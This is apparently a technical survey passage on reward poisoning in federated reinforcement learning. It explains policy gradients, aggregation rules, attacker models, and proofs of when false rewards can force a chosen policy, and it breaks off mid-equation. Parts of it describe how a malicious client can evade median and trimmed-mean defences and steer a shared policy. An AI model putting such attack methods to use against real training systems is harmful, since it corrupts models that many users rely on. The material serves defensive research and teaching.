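# Reward Manipulation by Malicious Clients in Federated Reinforcement Learning

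## Federated reinforcement learning and the ways a client can corrupt it

In federated reinforcement learning, several participants train one decision-making policy together while each keeps its own experience private. It combines two older techniques. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, each use their own data to compute a correction to a shared model, and a central server combines the corrections. Researchers have proposed using federated reinforcement learning for hospitals, driverless cars, robots and networked sensors.

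Under this arrangement, the server cannot check how a client arrived at its correction. A client that learns from falsified scores can follow the agreed procedure exactly and still send a correction that makes the shared policy worse for everyone.

### States, rewards and the policy gradient

Suppose five firms run delivery robots and want one driving policy for all of them. The state is a robot's current situation, including its position, battery level, parcel and camera images. An action is what the robot does next, such as turning left. The reward is a number that follows each action. In this example, a robot earns ten points for each parcel it delivers and loses one for every minute on the road. The record of states, actions and rewards from one trip is a trajectory, and the total reward of a trajectory is its return. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that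 arrives $h$ steps into the trip by $\gamma^h$, where $\gamma$ is a little below one.

The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, in practice the many adjustable weights of a neural network. Training means changing $\theta$ so that the expected return rises, and the direction of steepest rise is the policy gradient. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would take an average over every trip a robot might make, so a client estimates it from a sample. The simplest estimate goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. Up to notation, this is the form that Fang, Wang and Gong give in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for a client with a batch of $B$ trajectories,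 each $H$ steps long:

$$g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h^k\mid s_h^k)\Big]\times\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^h r_h^k-b\Big]$$

The left bracket is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the actions of trip $k$ more likely. The right bracket is a single number, the return of that trip minus a baseline $b$. Each trip moves the parameters in its own direction if its return is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below, by an amount that grows with the gap. Dividing by $B$ averages over the batch.

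For example, a robot at a junction can take an alley or the main road. One parameter $w$ governs the choice, and at $w=0$ the two are equally likely. Williams shows that the left bracket equals $1-p$ when the robot takes the alley and $-p$ when it takes the main road, where $p$ is the probability of the alley. At $w=0$, these values are +0.5 and −0.5. The robot makes two trips, with no discounting for simplicity. The alley takes eight minutes, for a return of 2, and the main road takes two minutes, for a return of 8. With a baseline of 5, the alley trip contributes 0.5 × (2 − 5) = −1.5 and the main-road trip contributes −0.5 × (8 − 5) = −1.5. The update is their average, −1.5, which makes the alley less likely.

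If the robot's scanner logs the alley parcel twice, the return of that trip becomes 12 and its contribution becomes 0.5 × (12 − 5) = +3.5. The update is then (3.5 − 1.5) / 2 = +1.0, which now favours the slow route even though all of the client's code ran correctly.

Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction that increases expected reward, provided that the baseline does not depend on the action taken. The proof holds wherever the reward comes from, so if the rewards are false, the average update points in a direction that increases the expected false reward.

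The baseline in the example is a constant, but most implementations use a forecast that varies with the state. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory course Spinning Up, describes the usual choice, which is the average return expected from a given state under the current policy. A second neural network, the critic, learns this forecast alongside the policy by minimising its squared error against the returns that actually followed. The critic makes the updates less noisy because a delay that was already forecast, such as one from a traffic jam, no longer counts against the robot's last turn. However, false rewards can corrupt the critic as well as the policy. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies systems in which the server averages the clients' critics as well as their policies and sends both back, so honest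 clients begin their next round with a critic trained partly on one client's invented rewards.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current global policy $\theta$ to all clients, or to a selection of them. Each firm's robots drive a batch of trips under that policy, and the firm computes its update $g_i$ from the trips. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the updates into one, and takes a step of size $\eta$ in the resulting direction. The standard rule is the average:

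$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

This is FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it, together with the term "federated learning", in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their version weights each client by the amount of data it holds, while Fang and colleagues weight all clients equally.

Systems differ in what clients send to the server. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021), each client sends a gradient and the server updates the policy. In other systems, each client updates its own copy of the policy several times and sends the resulting parameters. McMahan and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent if clients take a single local step, but they diverge over many steps, and Ma and colleagues have each client take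 50 per round. If a client falsifies its rewards at the first of these steps, it runs its next episodes with an already distorted policy. The false rewards therefore affect the data it collects later, whereas a false label in a fixed dataset cannot change the rest of the data.

Clients could avoid all this by sending the server their trajectories and letting it do the learning. They keep their trajectories to protect privacy and reduce communication. Fan and colleagues give the example of hospitals that each have too few admission records to learn a good treatment policy alone and are barred from sharing them. Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that methods that share raw trajectories require communication that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Their own algorithm sends compressed statistics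 instead, and they prove that its communication grows only with the logarithm of that number. Updates are still not perfectly private. McMahan and colleagues concede that for a simple enough text model, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed.

The server has only the policy it sent out and the updates that came back. It has no record of where the robots went, what they did or what they scored, so it cannot determine whether a parcel arrived twice or a scanner misfired. In Fan and colleagues' model, it also has no information about whether any malicious client exists, and it cannot track a client's behaviour from round to round. McMahan and colleagues had listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems a deployed system must solve, but left those problems outside the scope of their paper.

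### Where a client can cheat

A dishonest client has three places to intervene, and they follow the order of the computation.

Reward poisoning changes only the rewards. The robots really drive, and the client records their states and actions accurately and computes its update as agreed. In the REINFORCE formula, this alters only the right bracket, which contains the rewards.

Trajectory poisoning changes the rest of the record, or the behaviour it records. A client might log the alley as the main road, feed its cameras doctored images, or ignore the policy and steer at random. Random steering does damage even if the client records everything truthfully, because the formula assumes that the actions came from the current policy. Many papers call both reward poisoning and trajectory poisoning "data poisoning". Ma and colleagues instead call an attack weak if it changes only data such as rewards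 and states, and strong if it can also manipulate the actions.

In update forging, the client skips the trips or discards their result, then sends any vector it chooses. The literature usually calls this "model poisoning", and Fang and colleagues mention random noise as its crudest form. Such a client is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, whether through malice or broken hardware.

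Update forging is the greatest of these powers because a forger can send any update a reward poisoner could, by privately working out what the false rewards would have produced. The reward poisoner is more limited, because each trip supplies one fixed direction (the left bracket), and with REINFORCE in the form above it controls only how much of each direction goes into the sum. With a batch of 16 trips and a policy of 10,000 parameters, it can therefore push the policy in one local step only along combinations of 16 directions out of a possible 10,000. Refinements that credit each action only with the rewards that came after it loosen this limit, since they let false rewards weight each step of a trip separately, but they do not remove it.

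If a defence is proven to withstand a given number of Byzantine clients, it also withstands the same number of reward poisoners. But an attack that succeeds with forged updates may not be possible with false rewards alone.

Reward poisoning can require less access than forging updates. An attacker who forges updates must control the software that sends them to the server, while a reward poisoner may only need to tamper with a sensor's input, which can happen without the client's owner knowing. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy a networked device that takes part in the training and feed false signals to its sensors. They regard this as easy to do in practice, but Fang and colleagues call manipulation of environments and rewards often impractical and leave it out of their study.

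### How papers describe the attacker

An untargeted attack tries to lower the return of the global policy by any means, such as making parcels late, draining batteries or getting robots stuck in alleys. A targeted attack tries to install behaviour the attacker has chosen, for instance a policy that sends every firm's robots down one toll road. Ma and colleagues write both as a single optimisation problem in which only the quantity to minimise changes, from the global policy's return in an untargeted attack to the distance between the server's final policy and the attacker's desired policy in a targeted one. A targeted attack can succeed without lowering the average return much, so a server that monitors only the average could miss it.

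The attack budget $\epsilon$ limits how far the falsified data may lie from the true data. In the scanner example, a total budget of ten points lets the attacker move the client's update from −1.5 to at most +1.0. To reach +16, the attacker would need 70 extra points, or seven phantom parcels on one trip. Ma and colleagues apply the budget to each local step separately, so in their experiments, with 50 steps a round for 200 rounds, the attacker can use the full budget 10,000 times. No server can enforce the budget, because the server never receives the rewards. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, about how difficult tampering is or how much a sensor can plausibly misreport, and a result for a small $\epsilon$ gives no protection against an attacker who exceeds it.

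Papers also fix the fraction of malicious clients, usually written $\alpha$, and nearly always keep it below one half. Fan and colleagues do this and let a client be honest in some rounds and Byzantine in others.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Every attacker who controls a client receives the current global policy, because the server sends it. Ma and colleagues' attacker also knows its own observations and its own model, but has no prior knowledge of how the environment works. Fang and colleagues define a partial-knowledge attacker, who knows the server's aggregation rule and the updates of all the clients under its control, and a full-knowledge attacker, who also knows every other client's update. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) makes the strongest assumption, allowing malicious machines to know the entire system and to collude.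 Full knowledge is hard to get when honest clients send their updates privately to the server, so an attack that works without it is a more practical threat. A defence is still more useful if it holds against an attacker who has it.

### Average, median and trimmed mean

In the junction example, four honest firms send updates of −1.8, −1.5, −1.4 and −1.3 for the parameter $w$, all against the alley. The fifth firm's honest update would be −1.5. The double-counting scanner changes it to +1.0, and if the firm forges its update, it can send any number, such as +16.

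FedAvg averages the five numbers. The coordinate-wise median sorts them and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. With a share of 20 per cent, it drops the highest and lowest numbers.

| Update from the fifth client | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (honest) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.47 |
| +1.0 (false rewards) | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
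| +16 (forged) | +2.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Under FedAvg, the false rewards slow learning by a third, and the forged update reverses it. With a step size of 0.1, the honest average lowers the probability of choosing the alley from 50 to about 46 per cent, while the forged update raises it to about 55. A larger forgery would shift the average further, without limit, which is why Yin and colleagues write that a single faulty machine can skew a plain average arbitrarily. The median and the trimmed mean are examples of robust aggregation, which limits how far a minority of clients can shift the result. Real policies have many parameters, and "coordinate-wise" means that the server repeats the calculation separately for each one, so the combined update can be one that no client sent.

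The cap depends on how many clients are malicious. If the firm that sent −1.3 also forges +16, the median stays at −1.4, but a trimmed mean that drops only one number from each end jumps to about +4.4 because one forged value remains. The share discarded from each end has to be at least as large as the share of malicious clients. If three of the five firms forge +16, the median is also +16, and neither method works.

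Even below those limits, a bad client keeps some influence, as in the table, where the median moved from −1.5 to −1.4. Yin and colleagues found that malicious machines can cause a significant loss by sending only moderate values, which are hard to detect. They also showed, for a well-behaved class of supervised problems, that no algorithm, whatever its aggregation rule, can bring the error below a term proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of data points on each machine. This minimum error shrinks as each machine gets more data.

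Robust rules also have a drawback when every client is honest. The fifth firm may work in a district where the alleys really are quicker, in which case +1.0 is its honest update. Such differences between honest clients are called heterogeneity. The median treats this firm the same as one with a tampered scanner, and the server cannot tell them apart from the number alone.

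## How a false reward differs from a false label

Label flipping is the closest counterpart to reward poisoning in supervised federated learning. A client labels its pictures of cats as dogs, trains on them normally and sends the resulting update. In the version that *Cronus* (2019) describes, all malicious clients flip their labels in the same way. In both label flipping and reward poisoning, the client runs the correct computation on false data. But the survey *Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a classifier learns from existing labelled examples, while a policy keeps generating its data by interacting with an environment.

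### Ten clients and two actions

Ten clients train a policy for a task with one state and two actions. Action A pays a reward of 1 and action B pays 0. The policy chooses A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the sigmoid function of a single parameter $z$. As at the junction, each trip's reward is multiplied by $1-p$ for A and by $-p$ for B. Averaging over how often each action occurs gives the expected gradient:

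$$p(1-p)\,r_A-(1-p)\,p\,r_B=p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)$$

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for softmax policies, which turn each action's score into a probability. The sigmoid is the two-action case.

At $p=0.5$, an honest client sends 0.25 and a client that swaps the two rewards sends −0.25. If one of ten clients swaps them, FedAvg produces (9 × 0.25 − 0.25) / 10 = 0.20, so the update is a fifth smaller but keeps its direction. With a step size of 1 and exact expected gradients, ten honest clients raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 in 13 rounds, while nine honest clients and one swapper take 17.

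One malicious client among the ten can reverse the direction of the average update only by exaggerating. If it reports a swapped gap $k$ times as large as the true one, the average gap is $(9-k)/10$, which is negative only when $k$ exceeds nine. Two malicious clients would each need a factor above four. These thresholds don't depend on $p$, because all clients hold the same policy and the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies every update equally.

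A malicious client can falsify a label only by choosing another from a fixed list, but it can report an arbitrarily large reward.

### Slow recovery

Suppose the cheat reports a swapped gap 109 times as large as the true one. The average gap is then −10, and $p$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 in nine rounds. After the cheat stops, all ten clients are honest, and each has an expected gradient of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 1/25 of its starting value. They need about 110 rounds to bring $p$ back to 0.5.

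The gradient is weak because honest clients now rarely try A. One trip in a hundred takes it and contributes 0.99, while the other 99 contribute nothing. A client that makes 16 trips a round tries A in only about 15 per cent of rounds. The same factor slows an attacker on the way down, and one with a swapped gap of 19 would need more than 100 rounds to do the same damage.

A classifier behaves differently. In this example, the ten clients train one on pictures whose true label is A, and $p$ is now the probability that it assigns to A. The usual training objective raises the logarithm of the probability of the given label, so a picture labelled A contributes a gradient of $1-p$ and a picture labelled B contributes $-p$. The table gives the average update of the ten clients in each system.

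| $p$ | Policy, all honest | Policy, one swaps rewards | Classifier, all honest | Classifier, one flips labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

At $p=0.5$, the two attacks do the same proportional damage. At $p=0.01$, the classifier's gradient from honest clients has grown to 0.99, a hundred times the policy's. The pictures labelled A are still in the dataset however badly the model performs, so honest clients would bring the classifier back to $p=0.5$ in six rounds.

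In one respect the flipped label does more harm. With one flipper, the classifier's average gradient is $0.9-p$, so $p$ settles at 0.9. The policy's $p$ still rises towards 1 with one swapper, but at four fifths of the normal speed.

Self-generated data explain only part of the weakness. The expected gradient is small because the objective is linear in the action probabilities. If the clients learned from a fixed log in which half the trips had tried A, and reweighted it to match the current policy, the gradient would be steadier because every batch would contain successes, but its expected value at $p=0.01$ would still be 0.0099. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that an objective of this kind can keep gradient ascent in a poor region for a number of steps that grows with the number of actions. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language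 Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the rewards vary little under the current policy, even if a much better policy exists.

With three actions, the delay can be far longer. Mei and colleagues gave the actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and used exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the best one after 100 steps. With starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. In this second run, the probability of the best action fell at first, although every reward was true. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this "self-trapping" and note that the delay can be exponentially long. If an attacker moved a policy into such a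 region and then left, ordinary training could keep it there.

Mei and colleagues proved that in these simple tasks the policy always escapes the trap eventually and reaches the best action, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Their proof assumes exact gradients, but *Small steps no more* (2025) describes similar guarantees for gradients estimated from sampled rewards.

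Designers can also shorten the delay with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. A bonus of weight 0.5 raises the honest gradient at $p=0.01$ from 0.0099 to about 0.033. However, the bonus also makes the policy settle at $p=0.88$ instead of 1, and one swapper lowers this to 0.83.

Feedback of this kind also occurs in semi-supervised federated learning, where the model labels some of its own training examples. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) explains that the effect of label flipping can grow as training proceeds, because later training relies on the model's labels being correct.

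### A reward behind a gate

In the one-step task, honest clients always push $p$ the right way, even if weakly. With two steps, they can push the wrong way.

A robot first chooses between a main road, which pays a certain 0.5, and a gate, which it enters with probability $q$. Behind the gate it takes A, which pays 1, with probability $p$, and otherwise B, which pays 0. The best policy enters the gate and takes A. The expected return is $qp+0.5(1-q)$, and each choice has its own parameter and expected gradient:

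$$\text{gate: } q(1-q)(p-0.5)\qquad\qquad \text{action A: } q\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose an attacker has pushed $p$ down to 0.1 and then left, with $q$ still at 0.5. Under this policy the gate gives an average reward of 0.1, less than the road. Honest clients with true rewards therefore send a gradient of −0.1 for the gate. This gradient is correct for the current policy but leads away from the best one. Action A still has a positive gradient of 0.045, which weakens as fewer trips pass through the gate. With a step size of 1, the honest updates cut $q$ from 0.5 to about 0.07 over nearly 100 rounds before $p$ passes 0.5 and the gate becomes worthwhile again.

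The factor $q$ in the second gradient is the share of trips that reach the choice between A and B. Mei and colleagues' general formula contains the same factor for every state. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.01, A's gradient is about 0.0001, and one trip in 10,000 reaches the reward. Longer tasks make the reward even harder to reach. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a chain of states in which the probability that random exploration reaches the goal shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. A policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however poor the policy is.

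Operators can limit the damage by starting some trips behind the gate. Mei and colleagues' proof for tasks with many states requires every state to have some chance of being the starting point. They also construct a task that doesn't meet this requirement, where training can settle on a suboptimal policy. Training can easily start from any state in a simulator, but this is often impossible in the real world.

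Zheng and Chen (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that the damage a malicious client does depends on which states it attacks, even when it constructs its updates in the same way.

### Credit for earlier actions

A flipped label affects the gradient of one example, while a false reward changes the credit given to all the actions that led to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a false reward of ten points adds about 3.7 points to the credit of an action taken 100 steps earlier. The plain REINFORCE formula weights every action in an episode by the episode's total return, so the false reward changes the credit of later actions as well.

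In the two-step task with $p$ and $q$ both at 0.5, the honest gradient for the gate is zero. A cheat that swaps the rewards behind the gate reports 0 for A and 1 for B. The average reward there is still 0.5, so its gradient for the gate is also zero. A second cheat reports −1 for A and 0 for B. The gap between A and B is the same, but the average reward behind the gate is now −0.5, so its gradient for the gate is −0.25. Subtracting a constant from both rewards makes no difference in a one-step task, but here it discourages the robot from entering.

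An attacker can also misjudge these later effects. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) treat the differences from supervised learning mainly as difficulties for the attacker, who cannot see data the learner has not yet generated and may not know how the environment works. In their example, an attacker lures the learner into an action with a lower immediate reward, but that action leads to a state with a much higher one. Ma and colleagues cite this analysis in arguing that attacks designed for supervised federated learning do not carry over directly to federated reinforcement learning.

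### False rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some changes to the rewards cancel out over a trip. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which ones do so in every environment. They were studying reward shaping, in which designers add rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. The harmless additions come from a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the added reward is

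$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When the additions are discounted and summed over a trip, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The robot's actions cannot affect this amount, so the best policy stays the same. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, where the additions around any closed loop must sum to zero because otherwise a robot could collect reward by driving in circles.

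In the gate task without discounting, suppose the state behind the gate has a potential of −5 and every other state has a potential of zero. The robot then loses five points when it enters and gets them back when it finishes. Entering and taking A still yields a total reward of 1, and the road still yields 0.5. If the robot did not get the five points back, entering and taking A would yield −4, and the road would become the best choice.

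One client's false rewards have less effect in a federation. If all clients share an environment and take one local step per round, the average of their expected gradients equals the gradient for the average of their rewards. One malicious client among ten must therefore report an unrefunded toll of more than five points to make the road look better. If it also reports a refund that cancels the toll, even a toll of 5,000 points would leave the best policy unchanged. The attack budget is a poor measure of harm because it doesn't account for whether the reward changes cancel.

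Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any reward change that does not come from a potential can make a worse policy look best in some environment. The exceptions are multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding a constant to them. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, reporting 0.8 instead of 1 for A leaves the best policy of the gate task unchanged.

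A potential can still change how learning proceeds. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms that learn the value of each action, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as starting from different initial values. A malicious client could therefore use a potential to imitate a bad starting point, and Mei and colleagues' three-action experiment shows how harmful a bad start can be. Honest firms may also shape their rewards differently, and they would then send different updates even though they agree on the best policy.

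### Noise and rare successes

Honest clients in reinforcement learning send different updates even when their environments are identical, because chance determines which actions they try. Whether this variation hides a cheating client depends on the policy. At $p=0.5$ with 16 trips per client and no baseline, honest updates average 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A swapper's updates average −0.25 with the same spread, so the two averages are eight standard deviations apart and a server could easily separate the groups.

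At $p=0.01$, an honest client never takes A in its 16 trips in about 85 per cent of rounds, and so sends an update of exactly zero. A malicious client that records a reward of 0 whenever it takes A also sends zero. An honest client that takes A once sends about 0.06, which makes it the outlier. A filter that discards unusual updates would therefore keep the malicious client's update and discard the one that would help the policy recover. Even with ten honest clients, the median update is above zero in only about one round in 100, so aggregating by median would nearly stop the slow recovery that occurs under FedAvg.

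More data can restore the separation between the swapper and the honest clients, to about eight standard deviations with 1,600 trips per client. Noise also hinders the attacker, because random variation can outweigh the effect of a small false reward. Ma and colleagues attribute their attack's greater success against systems with critics partly to less noise in the updates.

Malicious updates can be hard to detect in supervised learning too. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (2023) says label flipping is hard to detect because it disturbs the gradient only slightly, and mentions two forged-update attacks that hide in the differences between honest gradients. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) adds that attackers can exploit these differences when clients hold different kinds of data. In reinforcement learning, exploration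 adds variation that remains even when all clients face the same task.

### Testing a policy

The server could try to judge a client by testing the model it submits. For a classifier, the server can keep a few hundred labelled pictures and test every submitted model on them. To test a policy directly, the server needs an environment to run it in.

The 2021 survey suggests regular safety assessments, with penalties for participants that score below a threshold. Ma and colleagues tried a related defence in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and gives better-scoring policies more weight in the average. Ten episodes can be too few to reveal a small change. In the ten-client example, one local step from $p=0.5$ moves an honest client's policy to about 0.56 and a swapper's to about 0.44. Over ten test trips each, the swapper's policy would score at least as well as the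 honest one more than a third of the time. A thousand trips would separate them reliably, which is practical in a fast simulator but much harder with real robots. A hospital could not test a suspect treatment policy on patients.

The test environment also has to match the clients' own. A policy from a district where the alleys really are quicker may score badly on the server's map. Fan and colleagues' defence, FedPG-BR, instead compares the clients' gradients with a robust reference.

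### A shared critic

In systems that also average the clients' critics, false rewards can also affect training through the shared critic. The damage depends on how the clients use the critic. If it only supplies a baseline, a false forecast leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on the action, but it makes the updates noisier. At $p=0.5$, a baseline of 0.5 makes every trip in the two-action task contribute 0.25. If a false critic raises the baseline to 1.5, a trip with A contributes −0.25 and a trip with B contributes 0.75. The average is still 0.25, but a client that happens to sample mostly A pushes the policy away from A.

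The error becomes a bias when the critic's forecast replaces rewards that have not yet arrived. In Ma and colleagues' actor-critic systems, the estimated value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted forecast for the next state. In the gate example with $p=0.9$, the state behind the gate is worth 0.9. If each critic is a table with one forecast per state, and nine clients submit 0.9 while the malicious client submits −4.1, the average is 0.4. Honest clients that rely on this forecast would rate the gate below the road, which is worth 0.5. At $q=0.5$, their expected gradient for the gate changes from +0.1 to −0.025, although every reward they recorded is true.

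The malicious client has to keep renewing the critic's error, because honest clients retrain the critic on true rewards in each round. It also needs accurate forecasts to plan its attack, so Ma and colleagues' attacker keeps two critics. It trains a public critic on false rewards and sends it to the server, and it trains a private critic on the true rewards to help decide how to falsify the next batch. An ordinary classifier has no separate critic for a false label to corrupt.

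### What stays the same

Averaging, the median and the trimmed mean work the same way on the server whether a client's update comes from pictures or from driving. The limits on the number of malicious clients are also the same. Zheng and Chen test the median and the trimmed mean in federated reinforcement learning, and *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Trim attack, which was designed specifically to defeat those two rules.

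Yin and colleagues proved their error bounds for data drawn from one fixed distribution. That assumption can be reasonable within a single round of reinforcement learning, because every client starts from the same policy and can make its trips independently. It fails between rounds, because an error that gets past the aggregation rule changes the policy, and the policy determines which trips the honest clients make next.

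## What has been proved about reward poisoning

Much of the theory of reward poisoning concerns a single learner and an attacker who can alter every reward. In a federation, the attacker can alter only the rewards of the clients it controls, which makes poisoning harder. The single-learner theorems still show which tasks are easy to poison and how large the false rewards must be.

### How large a false reward must be

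*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The attacker sees the table and knows how the environment works. It wants to make the learner prefer certain actions in certain states, and it succeeds if the expected number of steps on which the table disagrees with those preferences is finite.

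Raising every reward by $\Delta$ adds at most $\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of any action, and lowering every reward subtracts at most the same amount. The attacker can therefore close a gap between two actions of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. This gives a limit below which the learner is safe:

$$\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big]$$

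Here $Q^*$ gives the true values and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, so the bracket is the gap in value between the best action and the second best. If $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_1$, the learner eventually converges to the best policy whatever the attacker does. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the attacker can always succeed if $\Delta$ is above a second threshold, $\Delta_3$, which is $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap the attacker has to reverse.

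Between the two thresholds, neither guarantee applies. Suppose a learner repeats the two-action task forever with a discount factor of 0.9. Action A is worth 10 and action B 9, so the lead is 1. The learner is safe if $\Delta$ is below 0.05, and the attacker is sure to succeed if $\Delta$ is above 0.95. But a $\Delta$ of 0.6 is enough for an attack to succeed, because the attacker can report 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. In a five-state chain that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132, and attacks succeeded at 0.1.

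The safe threshold grows with the best action's lead over the others, so Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with a wide gap between good and bad actions. This helps only if the limit on how much the attacker can change rewards stays the same. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and a compromised sensor can then distort rewards by ten times as much, the system is no safer than before.

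An attack's speed depends on when the attacker chooses the false rewards as well as on their size. A non-adaptive attacker fixes a false reward for each move in advance, while an adaptive one chooses it after looking at the learner's current table. For grid worlds with few targeted states and a large enough $\Delta$, Zhang and colleagues proved that an adaptive attack needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. Their bound for the non-adaptive attack grows exponentially. This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that non-adaptive attacks must be slow, but their simulations suggest that they are. On chains of 3 to 12 states with the same limit on both attackers, the number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found and linearly for the adaptive attacks. A malicious client is well placed to adapt, because the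 server sends it the current global policy every round.

### Forcing a chosen policy

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) removed the cap on each false reward and studied how much poisoning it takes to force a complete policy on a learner. Their attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm. The environment is a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner maximises its average reward per step.

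The attacker wants its target policy to beat every other policy by a margin $m$. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states there are $|A|^{|S|}$ policies, too many to check one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to beat the policies that differ from the target in a single state. If $\rho^\dagger$ is the target's average reward, $\rho^{s,a}$ is the average reward of the policy that differs only by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu^{s,a}(s)$ is the share of time that this second policy spends in $s$, the attacker can subtract

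$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho^{s,a}-\rho^\dagger+m}{\mu^{s,a}(s)}\right\}$$

from the reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The numerator is the lead that the attacker must remove, and the denominator spreads it over the visits to $s$. In the repeated two-action task, forcing B with a margin of 0.1 means subtracting 1.1 from A, so that A appears to pay −0.1 and B still pays 0.

An attack of this kind always exists, and the smallest one does not need to change any reward by more than the largest entry of $\chi$. This is consistent with the safe threshold above because here there is no limit on how large the attacker's changes can be. The proof requires every policy to keep visiting every state. The gate task fails this condition because a robot that always takes the main road never visits the states behind the gate.

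As the learner improves, the attacker can make smaller changes to the rewards on average. Rakhsha and colleagues considered learners with sublinear regret, meaning that their average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero. The target policy is the best one under the false rewards, so the learner departs from it less and less often. The attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target, so the average change per step also shrinks to zero.

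It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows the environment. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks that require no knowledge of the environment's dynamics or the learner's algorithm. These attacks corrupt the rewards on a small fraction of training steps. They aim to make the learner adopt a policy that performs badly, which is easier than making it adopt a particular policy.

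### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

The result that poisoning is always possible assumes that an attacker can change each action's reward separately. Many learners instead describe actions by features, so a false reward for one action also changes their estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) characterises which of these tasks an attacker can poison with little manipulation of the rewards.

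They studied linear Markov decision processes, in which a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features describes each pair of state and action. The reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\beta_h$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An attack is cheap if its total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the learner still follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of them. To decide whether a cheap attack exists, one solves a convex optimisation problem for false weights $\hat\beta_h$:

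$$m^*=\max_{m,\hat\beta}\ m \quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
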